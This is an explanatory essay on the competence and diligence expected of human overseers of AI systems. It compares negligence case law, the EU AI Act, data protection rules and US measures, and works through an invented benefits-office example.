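# What standard of competence or diligence should human overseers of AI systems meet?

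## What an overseer does, and two ways of falling short

A human overseer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system monitors what the system does and intervenes when something goes wrong. For example, a radiologist might check the findings of a program that reads brain scans, or a clerk might approve or reject the sum that a program proposes to pay a family. When an output cannot take effect until a person has reviewed or approved it, the arrangement is called "human in the loop". Legislators and companies increasingly insist on such arrangements, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The rules seldom specify how good the overseer must be at noticing the system's faults.

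The omission has begun to matter in public benefits offices. In the United States, a 2025 federal law will make states with high error rates in food assistance (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) pay part of the cost of the benefits. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are now spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that scan applications for mistakes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a design in which a language model flags a discrepancy in a case file and an experienced reviewer confirms or dismisses the flag. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks welfare claims for review, and a spokesperson quoted in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* promised that a member of staff would always make the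 decision. That promise sets no standard for how well the staff member must do it.

### Monitoring and intervening

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it, whether by correcting one output, escalating a case or halting the system. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to designate and train overseers, and a colleague who happens to spot a mistake does not count as one. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so a person can complete every step of a review and still not provide effective oversight.

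They distinguish three things that oversight might achieve, in rising order of difficulty. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, so the person must already know what is going on. In error detection, the person notices when the system behaves inadequately and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to override the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, adding few enough mistakes of their own that the two together do better than either would alone. Most of the dispute about standards concerns error detection.

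*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes overseers as typically either experts in the field concerned, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight specialists trained in how AI fails. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of single outputs; systemic oversight, in which developers, for instance, watch for a decline in the system's performance over many cases; and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. This division limits what anyone can fairly expect of a clerk reviewing a single file. If a system treats one group of applicants worse than another, the pattern may show only across many files, where the clerk can't see it however carefully they review the one in front of them.

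Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. *Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or an office ignores their objections by default. *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including knowledge that a risk is imminent and of an action that would avert it. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help losing focus. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. Someone who overrides an admissions system to keep out applicants of a particular race may meet the other conditions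 and still fail this one.

An overseer can supply very little on that list alone. Causal power depends mostly on the provider (the organisation that develops the system), which builds the means of override, and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, usually the overseer's employer), which grants permission to use it. Formal permission may make little difference in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection rules in the EU's own institutions, gives an example in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort the unemployed into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because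 they feared scrutiny from above.

Epistemic access depends on both the overseer, who contributes knowledge of the field, and the organisations, which contribute the documents, an intelligible display, training on the system's known failures, and time. Self-control also depends on both, since the overseer must be conscientious and the employer is responsible for the length and monotony of the shift. Employers can influence fitting intentions too, although these seem the most personal condition. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, many employees passed notices on without proper review, although they could in theory have stopped wrong ones. EDPS attributes this partly to performance targets that rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy.

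Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an overseer who lacks any of them is not morally responsible for failing to prevent harm. They caution against applying this directly to law, where definitions of responsibility vary. They also leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting, which they call an important question. A legal or professional standard has to specify that level.

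### Competence and diligence

Competence is not one of the four conditions because, as Sterz and colleagues explain, it already contributes to them, above all to epistemic access and self-control. A competent person knows what a task requires and is able to do it. For setting standards, it still helps to treat competence separately and define it more narrowly. An overseer's *competence* is what he or she can detect and correct when trying, and *diligence* is the care with which he or she uses that competence.

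A careless overseer could have done better at the time by trying harder, while one who lacks competence could not and needs training, better tools or different work. The two can look identical in the office's records, because both approved a wrong output. Telling them apart requires further evidence, such as whether the overseer opened the file or how well he or she handles similar cases when known to be paying attention.

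*Automation bias* sits awkwardly across this line. The term refers to the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. Sterz and colleagues note that it becomes especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit may harden into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues allow two readings of this, as a failure of self-control or as a drift in the person's intentions. It looks like a lapse of diligence, but if almost anyone in the same chair would develop it, blaming the individual begins to seem less apt. (How strong the tendency is, and whether training reduces it, are matters for experiment.)

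Measuring an overseer's competence takes more than one number. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat the overseer's task as one of signal detection, after the theory psychologists use for decisions based on noisy evidence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), a person's accuracy in such tasks depends on both how well they can tell the cases apart and how readily they raise a flag. Separating the two requires two rates. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags.

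If 8 of 200 outputs are wrong, an overseer who rejects all 200 has a perfect catch rate but is useless, because the false-alarm rate is also 100%. An overseer who catches 6 of the 8 has a catch rate of 75%, but if they also flag 5% of the 192 correct outputs, they hold up about ten sound decisions to stop six bad ones. So when errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flags are mistaken, and each mistaken flag burdens someone. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests that organisations track both the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. The override count is hard to interpret by itself because it includes both good and bad interventions.

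### Negligence and the standard of care

Negligence is, roughly, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in similar circumstances. The *standard of care* is the level of conduct below which a person is legally negligent. CALI's *Negligence*, an open casebook for law students, explains that this standard is objective. A court asks what a hypothetical reasonable person would have done or should have known in the defendant's position. A subjective standard would depend on what the defendant actually thought, knew or intended.

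Negligence depends on how someone acted, so a bad outcome does not prove it. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), a plug on a water main gave way during an exceptionally severe frost and flooded a house. The company had taken precautions against the frosts a prudent person would expect from experience, and the English court held that the failure of those precautions did not make the company negligent. By the same reasoning, missing an AI error does not by itself show that an overseer was at fault.

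How much precaution is reasonable depends on what is at stake. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore, Judge Learned Hand put the balance into algebra. If *P* is the probability of harm, *L* the size of the loss and *B* the burden of the precaution, then leaving the precaution out tends to be negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

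Suppose that reading a file costs an office $3 in staff time, that one AI recommendation in 25 is wrong, and that a wrong one costs a family $600. The expected loss from approving a recommendation without reading the file is then $24. Reading prevents only part of that loss, because the reader may miss the error. A reader who catches three errors in four saves $18 on average, and one who catches half saves $12. The value of care therefore depends on the competence of the person taking it. CALI warns that the formula guides judgment and does not settle cases mechanically, and courts do not always have figures like these.

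It also doesn't settle who the reasonable person is when the defendant is an AI overseer. The reasonable person might be an ordinary member of the public, an ordinary trained reviewer, or someone with the overseer's own strengths and weaknesses.

### An invented case: the benefits office

Suppose reviewers at a benefits office each check 200 AI recommendations a day, and a recommendation takes effect only when a reviewer approves it. On a typical day, 8 of the 200 are wrong, and the ordinary qualified reviewer catches 6 of them. Assume that all the reviewers have the same false-alarm rate, so that differences in their catch rates reflect how well they can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, not how readily they object.

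Reviewer A is conscientious. He opens every file and follows all the office's instructions, but he catches only 4 of the 8. One day he reads a file in which the AI has wrongly recommended stopping a family's payments. He approves it, missing an error that the ordinary reviewer would have caught, and the family loses its income. Reviewer B is the most able person in the office and catches 7 of the 8 when she reads the files. One day she approves a recommendation without opening the file. It contains the same kind of error, which she would have caught if she had looked, and another family loses its income.

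| Reviewer | Errors caught out of 8 | Catch rate | How the harmful error got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary qualified reviewer | 6 | 75% | – |
| Reviewer A | 4 | 50% | He read the file and did not see the error |
| Reviewer B | 7 when she reads the files | 87.5% | She did not open the file |

A fell short in competence and B in diligence, but the difference doesn't help the two families. If B lapsed only once that day, she still caught 6 of the 8 errors, as many as the ordinary reviewer and two more than A. Because 192 of the 200 recommendations were correct, approving a file unread would be right 96% of the time, so she would rarely have learned from experience not to do it.

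The office may also be partly at fault. Reviewing 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day leaves 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. Chohlas-Wood cites a case study in which experienced American caseworkers took just under 5 minutes to check the income section of a case and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. At 5 minutes each, 200 files would take more than 16 hours. The American caseworkers were doing a somewhat different job, and the invented files may be simpler, but the gap is wide enough to question whether the quota left time for proper review.

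There are three competing views on how to judge the two reviewers and their employer. A *common professional standard* requires every overseer to show the skill and care of an ordinary qualified person in that role, whatever their own ability. An *individual-ability standard* bases each overseer's duty on what that person can detect. An *organisational duty* makes the provider or deployer, rather than the overseer, responsible for making the oversight work.

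## What current rules require of the overseer

Whether Reviewer A, Reviewer B or their employer has broken a rule depends partly on where the benefits office is. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed provisions on oversight, and it would class the office's system as high-risk because a public authority uses it to decide who receives essential benefits. Data protection law in the EU and the United Kingdom, California's rules for businesses and a White House memorandum to federal agencies set their own tests. None of these rules sets a minimum catch rate for overseers. The AI Act mainly concerns what an overseer is able to do, while the data protection rules depend more on what a person did with the particular decision, so A and B fare differently under each.

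### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 of the AI Act imposes no duty on the overseer. It binds the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

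- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, with a view to detecting and dealing with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools of interpretation are available;
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

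Most of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed have a counterpart here, but fitting intentions do not. The powers to override and stop the system give the overseer causal power, and understanding and interpretation provide epistemic access. The clause on automation bias has some bearing on self-control, though it requires overseers only to be aware of the tendency, not to resist it successfully.

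Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to monitor the system. If the provider has supplied clear documentation, an intelligible display and a working override, A's failure to see half the errors does not by itself put the provider in breach. It might be evidence of a breach, for instance if most reviewers missed the same errors because the display hid the relevant figure. Article 14 mentions detection as a purpose of monitoring but sets no minimum detection rate. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, but no equivalent requirement covers the accuracy of the person checking the system.

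Article 14 also requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Requiring overseers of every high-risk system to catch the same share of errors would fit badly with that, because missed errors in a benefits file and in a medical device can do very different amounts of harm.

The Act comes closest to a numerical requirement in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

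A second reviewer can catch many of the false matches that the first one misses. If two people each catch 75% of false matches and their misses are independent, both will miss the same one 6.25% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), so together they catch 93.75%. Two people with A's catch rate of 50% would together catch 75%, the same as one ordinary reviewer. The real gain will usually be smaller because misses are rarely independent. A blurred photograph, for example, is hard for everyone. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If either person can block a match, two independent reviewers who each wrongly reject 5% of correct matches will together reject 9.75%. The Act specifies the number of reviewers but does not set any of these rates.

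### What the employer must supply

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use where it may present a serious enough risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They may still organise their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider indicates.

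Article 26 does not define "necessary". The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions but are not binding by themselves, give some guidance. *Recital 73*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers the measures that the provider should identify before the system reaches the market, and ties the overseer's competence, training and authority to carrying out the oversight role. Recital 91, on deployers, includes "an adequate level of AI literacy" in the necessary competence. The standard therefore depends on the overseer's job, which is sensible, but someone still has to decide how many errors a person doing that job may miss.

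B had, or may have had, competence, training, authority and support on the day she approved a file without opening it, but Article 26(2) does not expressly require her to use them. Her employer might still be in breach if the provider's instructions required reviewers to read every file and the office did nothing to make sure they did. It would be hard to argue that a single lapse by a capable person breached the employer's duty to assign oversight to someone competent.

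Article 4 separately covers AI literacy for staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that these staff had a sufficient level of literacy. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to "support the development of AI literacy". Providers and deployers must take account of their staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context, and the people on whom the system will be used. Under the new text, they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

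The legislators explained in the recitals that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The adopted text was a compromise. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted a purely voluntary model and Parliament preferred a more prescriptive one.

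A deployer of a high-risk system could not easily rely on the new sentence to excuse an incompetent overseer, because it limits the literacy obligation in Article 4 and the Omnibus left Article 26(2) unchanged. Still, the sentence suggests that the legislators were reluctant to promise that any named employee would reach a given level of literacy.

### When the European rules apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The Omnibus, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, moved the dates:

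| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025; new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses listed in Annex III (such as public benefits, recruitment and credit) | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I (such as medical devices and lifts) | 2 August 2028 |

The Act generally applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that installed its system in 2026 and never significantly changed its design could therefore have almost four more years before Article 26(2) applied to its choice of reviewers.

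The European Union attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards. But the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Of the three articles, only the one on literacy binds anyone for now, and it does not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### The missing detail: standards and guidelines

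A European technical standard could define "necessary competence" in more detail. Such standards are voluntary, but once the Commission cites one in the Official Journal, if a provider follows it, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write the standards, adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the key ones available by the last quarter of 2026.

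The planned standard on human oversight is now Part 3 of EN 18229, numbered prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft. It was to be part of EN 18229-1, and VDE, the German electrical engineering association, still uses that number, as does the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The May 2026 draft of Part 1, in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for Part 3, gives 7 August 2026 as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. The drafters must then deal with the comments before the text can be final.

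DIN's published contents list shows that the draft goes well beyond the wording of Article 14. It includes clauses on how quickly a person must be able to react, overload and conflict, reviewing oversight assignments, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, testing for automation bias, and training material for overseers. A clause headed "Manual reviewer competency requirements" is in the part on remote biometric identification, not among the general oversight provisions.

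It is unclear from the headings whether any of these tests has a score that a person must reach. Testing for automation bias could mean checking whether a display encourages people to accept wrong outputs, which would test the product, or checking whether a particular reviewer accepts them, which would test the person. The scope suggests that the tests are mainly of the product, since DIN describes the standard as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. That includes many providers, but the benefits office may only have bought the system.

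The Commission's guidelines add little on this point so far. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), part of the same package, leaves the requirements for such systems and the obligations of providers and deployers to later guidelines. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported that comments were open until 23 June and that the date of a final version was unclear. The Omnibus directs the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among others, so the Commission should eventually explain what "necessary competence" means.

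Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Under the draft, a company therefore cannot avoid the Act's requirements by putting a reviewer at the end of the process, though data protection law treats human involvement differently.

### Rules that a human reviewer can switch off

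Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Most exceptions to this right carry safeguards, such as a right to human intervention. If a person meaningfully takes part in the decision, it is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Organisations therefore have a reason to involve a human, and regulators have had to define what counts as meaningful involvement.

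Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, human oversight must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result does not provide meaningful oversight. "Competence" is ambiguous, since in European legal usage it can mean an official's power to act as well as a person's skill, though the guidelines elsewhere pair authority with "capability", which suggests that skill is meant.

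In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it even harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by involving a human. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. Having a bank employee sign the refusal does not necessarily change that.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act generally makes solely automated decisions easier to use, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and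 contest the result. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations on the point.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, explained the phrase more fully in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act. Under the guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. Organisations should also train them. The Department for Work and Pensions' promise that a member of staff will always make the decision would satisfy the guidance only if staff meet these standards in practice.

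California's test is the most concrete. The state's privacy agency has adopted regulations on automated decision-making technology, which took effect in January 2026 and give businesses already using it for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply. They cover decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. If the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, the business must notify consumers, explain the technology on request and often let them opt out. A business avoids these duties if a person does the following:

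- knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a county benefits office, but they would treat the two reviewers differently if a lender employed both. When B approves a recommendation without opening the file, she has not reviewed or analysed anything, and the technology has in effect made the decision. A opens the file, considers the evidence and has the power to refuse. As long as he knows how to interpret the output, he probably counts as human involvement, even though he misses half the errors. B therefore fails the test through a lapse in diligence, although she is the abler reviewer, and A probably passes despite his lack of competence.

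Under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, the result is closer to the reverse. A's record raises the question of whether he has the necessary competence, while B's record on the files she reads suggests that she does.

### American federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to give operators of "high-impact" AI enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The training should be periodic and specific to the system in use. Agencies must also provide for human oversight and intervention. They had a year to put these practices in place or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in some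 circumstances.

Of the rules compared here, the memorandum's requirement comes closest to making someone test the overseer, but it leaves the content of the assessment to each agency and sets no passing score. An agency could satisfy it with a quiz on the user manual or with a set of case files containing known errors, which would measure different things. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, so it does not bind the states that run food assistance offices.

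### Is there a pass mark?

| Rule | Knowledge | Training | Authority | Tested level of performance | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's capacities, limits and output; awareness of automation bias | Only for the two people who verify a biometric match | To disregard, override, reverse or stop | None | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | "Necessary competence" | "Necessary" | "Necessary", with support | None | Deployer |
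| AI Act, Article 4 | AI literacy suited to the staff and context | Measures to support literacy | Not covered | None; no guaranteed level for any individual | Provider or deployer |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | All the relevant data; competence to change the decision | Not specified | To change the decision | None | Organisation controlling the data |
| UK Act of 2025, with ICO guidance | How to weigh and interpret the recommendation | Expected by the ICO | To go against the recommendation | None | Organisation controlling the data |
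| California's regulations | How to interpret and use the output | Not specified | To make or change the decision | None | Business |
| M-25-21 | Enough to interpret and act on the output | Periodic and specific to the system | Human oversight and intervention | Assessment required, but no score | Federal agency |

None of the current rules in the table sets a pass mark for detecting faults, though the final European standard might introduce one for some uses. The rules still contain a minimum, because a person can fall short of "necessary competence" just as a person can fall short of reasonable care, which the law of negligence doesn't express in percentages either. Courts have had well over a century of cases to work out what reasonable care requires of a water company or a barge owner, but no court can have applied Article 26(2) to an overseer, because the article does not yet apply.

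### Three readings of "necessary competence"

The phrase can be read as setting any of the three standards. If it sets a common professional standard, "necessary" means what an ordinary qualified person in the role needs. An inspector would ask for the job description, the entry qualifications and the training records, and might compare A's 4 errors out of 8 with the ordinary reviewer's 6. That is fairly easy to check if people agree on what an ordinary reviewer is like. In a new role there may be no such agreement, and the inspector would have to compare A with the office's own staff, who might all be poorly trained.

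An individual reading is based on Article 26(2), which requires the people actually assigned to *have* the competence. A certificate is evidence of competence but not proof. Article 4 supports this reading because its measures must take account of what staff already know. On this reading, an inspector would want to see what the office knew about each reviewer's ability and whether it had matched the work to that ability. For A, that could mean more training, simpler files or a second reviewer. The inspector would need each person's results on cases where the right answer is known, but nothing in Article 26 expressly requires a deployer to produce them.

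The organisational reading is based on the word "support" and on the provision's grammar, which makes the deployer the one who must act. An inspector could check the daily quota, how long reviewers spend on each file, whether managers discourage overrides, and whether anybody responds when a reviewer reports a fault. Much of this evidence would already exist. If the system's logs record when a reviewer opens and approves a file, six months of logs would show the average of 2 minutes and 24 seconds per file and any approvals B gave without opening the file. They would show much less about A, who opens every file, unless somebody had separately established which recommendations were wrong.

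These readings can be combined, because who owes the duty is a separate question from what level the overseer must reach. The AI Act is fairly clear that the deployer owes the duty. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower ceilings for smaller firms, and each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined. An employee who reviews files is not a deployer, because the system is used under the employer's authority. A doctor in independent practice who buys a diagnostic system and checks its findings herself may be both deployer and overseer, and would then have to ensure her own competence.

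The Act does not shield A or B from other consequences. Their employer could discipline them under ordinary employment law, and a family that lost its income might bring a negligence claim where national law allows one. (Claims under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for defective products, are separate and are brought against manufacturers.) A court hearing the negligence claim would have to decide what a reasonable overseer would have noticed in that file, and the AI Act contains no figure to start from.

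## The case for one professional standard for all overseers

A court deciding whether Reviewer A was negligent could draw on nearly two centuries of English cases about defendants whose best efforts were poor. Judges have usually held such defendants to the level of an ordinary competent person. A common professional standard would extend that rule to overseers.

### From a haystack to a hospital ward

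The rule began with *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which the defendant had stacked damp hay close to the edge of his land. Over five weeks people repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, and he once answered that "he would chance it". The stack caught fire, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. His lawyer argued that he had acted honestly to the best of his own judgment and should not be liable for lacking the highest intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal replied that a duty fitted to each person's judgment would vary as much as the length of each person's foot. He held the defendant to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

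Menlove is an odd example of honest incompetence. He knew about the danger, his stock was insured, and one of the judges suspected that he had the insurance in mind, so he might well have lost even under his own lawyer's test. He resembles Reviewer B, who could have avoided the harm, at least as much as Reviewer A, who tried and failed. But the rule the judges adopted covers both reviewers.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, defended the rule in *The Common Law* (1881). He thought it impossible to measure a person's powers and limitations precisely enough to base a legal duty on them. He gave more weight to the argument that a clumsy person's accidents trouble the neighbours as much as a careless person's, and that people who live together have to meet a common level of conduct. Holmes made exceptions for young children and for distinct incapacities that anyone can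 recognise, such as blindness. A poor eye for errors in benefits files is not that kind of incapacity, because the family cannot see it and A may not know he has it.

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the same standard as a qualified driver. Mrs Weston was learning to drive with a friend, Mr Nettleship, beside her. According to e-lawresources, a website of study notes, she panicked on a bend and failed to straighten the wheel. He grabbed the handbrake and tried to steer, but the car hit a lamp post and he broke his knee. Lord Denning said that a learner's "incompetent best is not good enough". Another judge, Lord Justice Megaw, compared the learner with a young surgeon and a newly qualified solicitor, according to a University of Cambridge teaching sheet.

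In *Cook v Cook* (1986), the High Court of Australia made an exception, lowering the standard for a driver whose passenger knew the driver was unskilled and had volunteered to supervise. The court abandoned the exception in 2008. It would not have helped a benefits reviewer anyway, because the family whose file is under review has not volunteered to supervise the reviewer.

The law compares skilled workers with an ordinary member of their occupation. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. The judge told the jury to apply the standard of the ordinary skilled person who professes to have the skill in question. A doctor who followed a practice accepted by a responsible body of doctors was not negligent merely because other doctors disagreed. This gave the medical profession much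 control over its own standard. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords reduced that control by holding that a judge may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, though it expected such cases to be rare.

*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986) is the closest of these cases to AI oversight. A junior doctor treating a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the readings of oxygen in the baby's blood were misleading. He asked a senior registrar to check an X-ray that showed where the catheter was. The registrar missed the mistake and later repeated it himself. The baby received too much oxygen and became nearly blind. Most of the Court of Appeal held that the standard depends on the post and makes no allowance for a doctor's inexperience in it. The junior doctor had nevertheless met it, because he had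 asked for help. The registrar, whose task was to check someone else's work, had not. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the oxygen had caused the blindness.)

### Why hold overseers to it

The family whose payments stop did not choose A as its reviewer. If the office assigns files at random, a family's chance of having an error caught depends on which reviewer gets its file. A common standard does not make A better at catching errors, but it gives every family the same legal claim when a reviewer misses something that an ordinary reviewer would have caught. If each reviewer had to catch only the errors he or she was able to detect, a family assigned to A would have a weaker claim as well as a worse reviewer.

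Employers and providers can also plan around a common standard. A provider designing a display needs to know what sort of person will read it. An office deciding whether one reviewer is enough needs to know what share of errors a reviewer is expected to catch, and it can hire and train people to reach that rate. Under an individual standard, the office would have to assess each reviewer to find out what that person was required to do.

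A standard adjusted to each reviewer's ability would also demand less of incompetent reviewers. Suppose A were required to catch only the 4 errors in 8 that he is able to catch. An office staffed entirely by people like him would let through 4 errors for every 200 files, twice as many as one with ordinary reviewers, yet no reviewer would have done anything wrong. The office might still have breached its own duty, but the standard for reviewers would give it no reason to hire better ones.

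Holmes's argument about measurement is weaker now than it was in 1881. An office can log how long a reviewer keeps a file open and test the reviewer on cases with known answers. In *Personalizing Negligence Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016) rely on such information to propose replacing the reasonable person with a "reasonable you". But the argument from the family's position does not depend on measurement, because the family would have lost the same income even if a court knew A's ability exactly.

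Some will object that this is unfair to A, who could not have done better. Tony Honoré, a legal philosopher at Oxford, answered this kind of objection in "Responsibility and Luck" (1988). He observed that people take credit for outcomes that owe something to luck, and that it would be hard to see anything as our own doing if we did not. Someone who claims the good outcomes may fairly have to answer for the bad ones too, including some that he or she could not have avoided. Honoré compared this to a bet that everyone has to make, and considered it fair if it applies to everyone impartially, if each person shares in the gains as well as the losses, and if each has enough general ability to come out ahead over time. On this view, the objective standard can be justified even though it works as a form of strict liability for people who cannot meet it.

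The argument suits drivers better than it suits A. Mrs Weston got the use of the roads in return for her risk. A gets a salary, but his employer keeps most of the saving from quick review. It is also unclear whether A has the ability Honoré requires. Leaving false alarms aside, he reaches the right result in 196 files out of 200, but he catches only half the errors, and the office employs him to catch errors. So Honoré gives a fair reason for compensating the family when A falls short, but a much weaker one for making A pay personally or treating him as a bad employee.

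### Whose profession?

All of this assumes that people know what an ordinary qualified overseer is. They more or less know what an ordinary qualified registrar on a hospital ward is, but AI oversight is newer and draws on both subject experts and specialists in AI failures.

Suppose that 5 of the day's 8 errors at the benefits office are misapplied benefit rules, and the other 3 occur because the system drops the second page of scanned payslips. An experienced caseworker who doesn't know about the scanning fault might find only the first 5. A specialist who knows about the fault but has never handled a claim might find only the other 3. Both would find fewer than the 6 that the ordinary reviewer catches. A legal standard based on the caseworker would excuse reviewers who miss the payslip errors, while one based on the specialist would excuse those who miss the misapplied rules, which are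 most of the errors.

Knowing how AI fails does not guarantee care, either. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a Minnesota case about deepfakes, an expert witness on AI and misinformation submitted a report, drafted with AI, that cited nonexistent academic articles.

American lawyers often use "professional standard" in a narrower sense. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, explains that in a malpractice case against a doctor or lawyer, the jury may consider only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customary practice, not whether that practice was reasonable. A defendant who followed a minority school of thought can still meet the standard. Choi stresses that this standard is not inherently higher or lower than ordinary reasonable care, because professionals may expect more or less of one another than a jury would.

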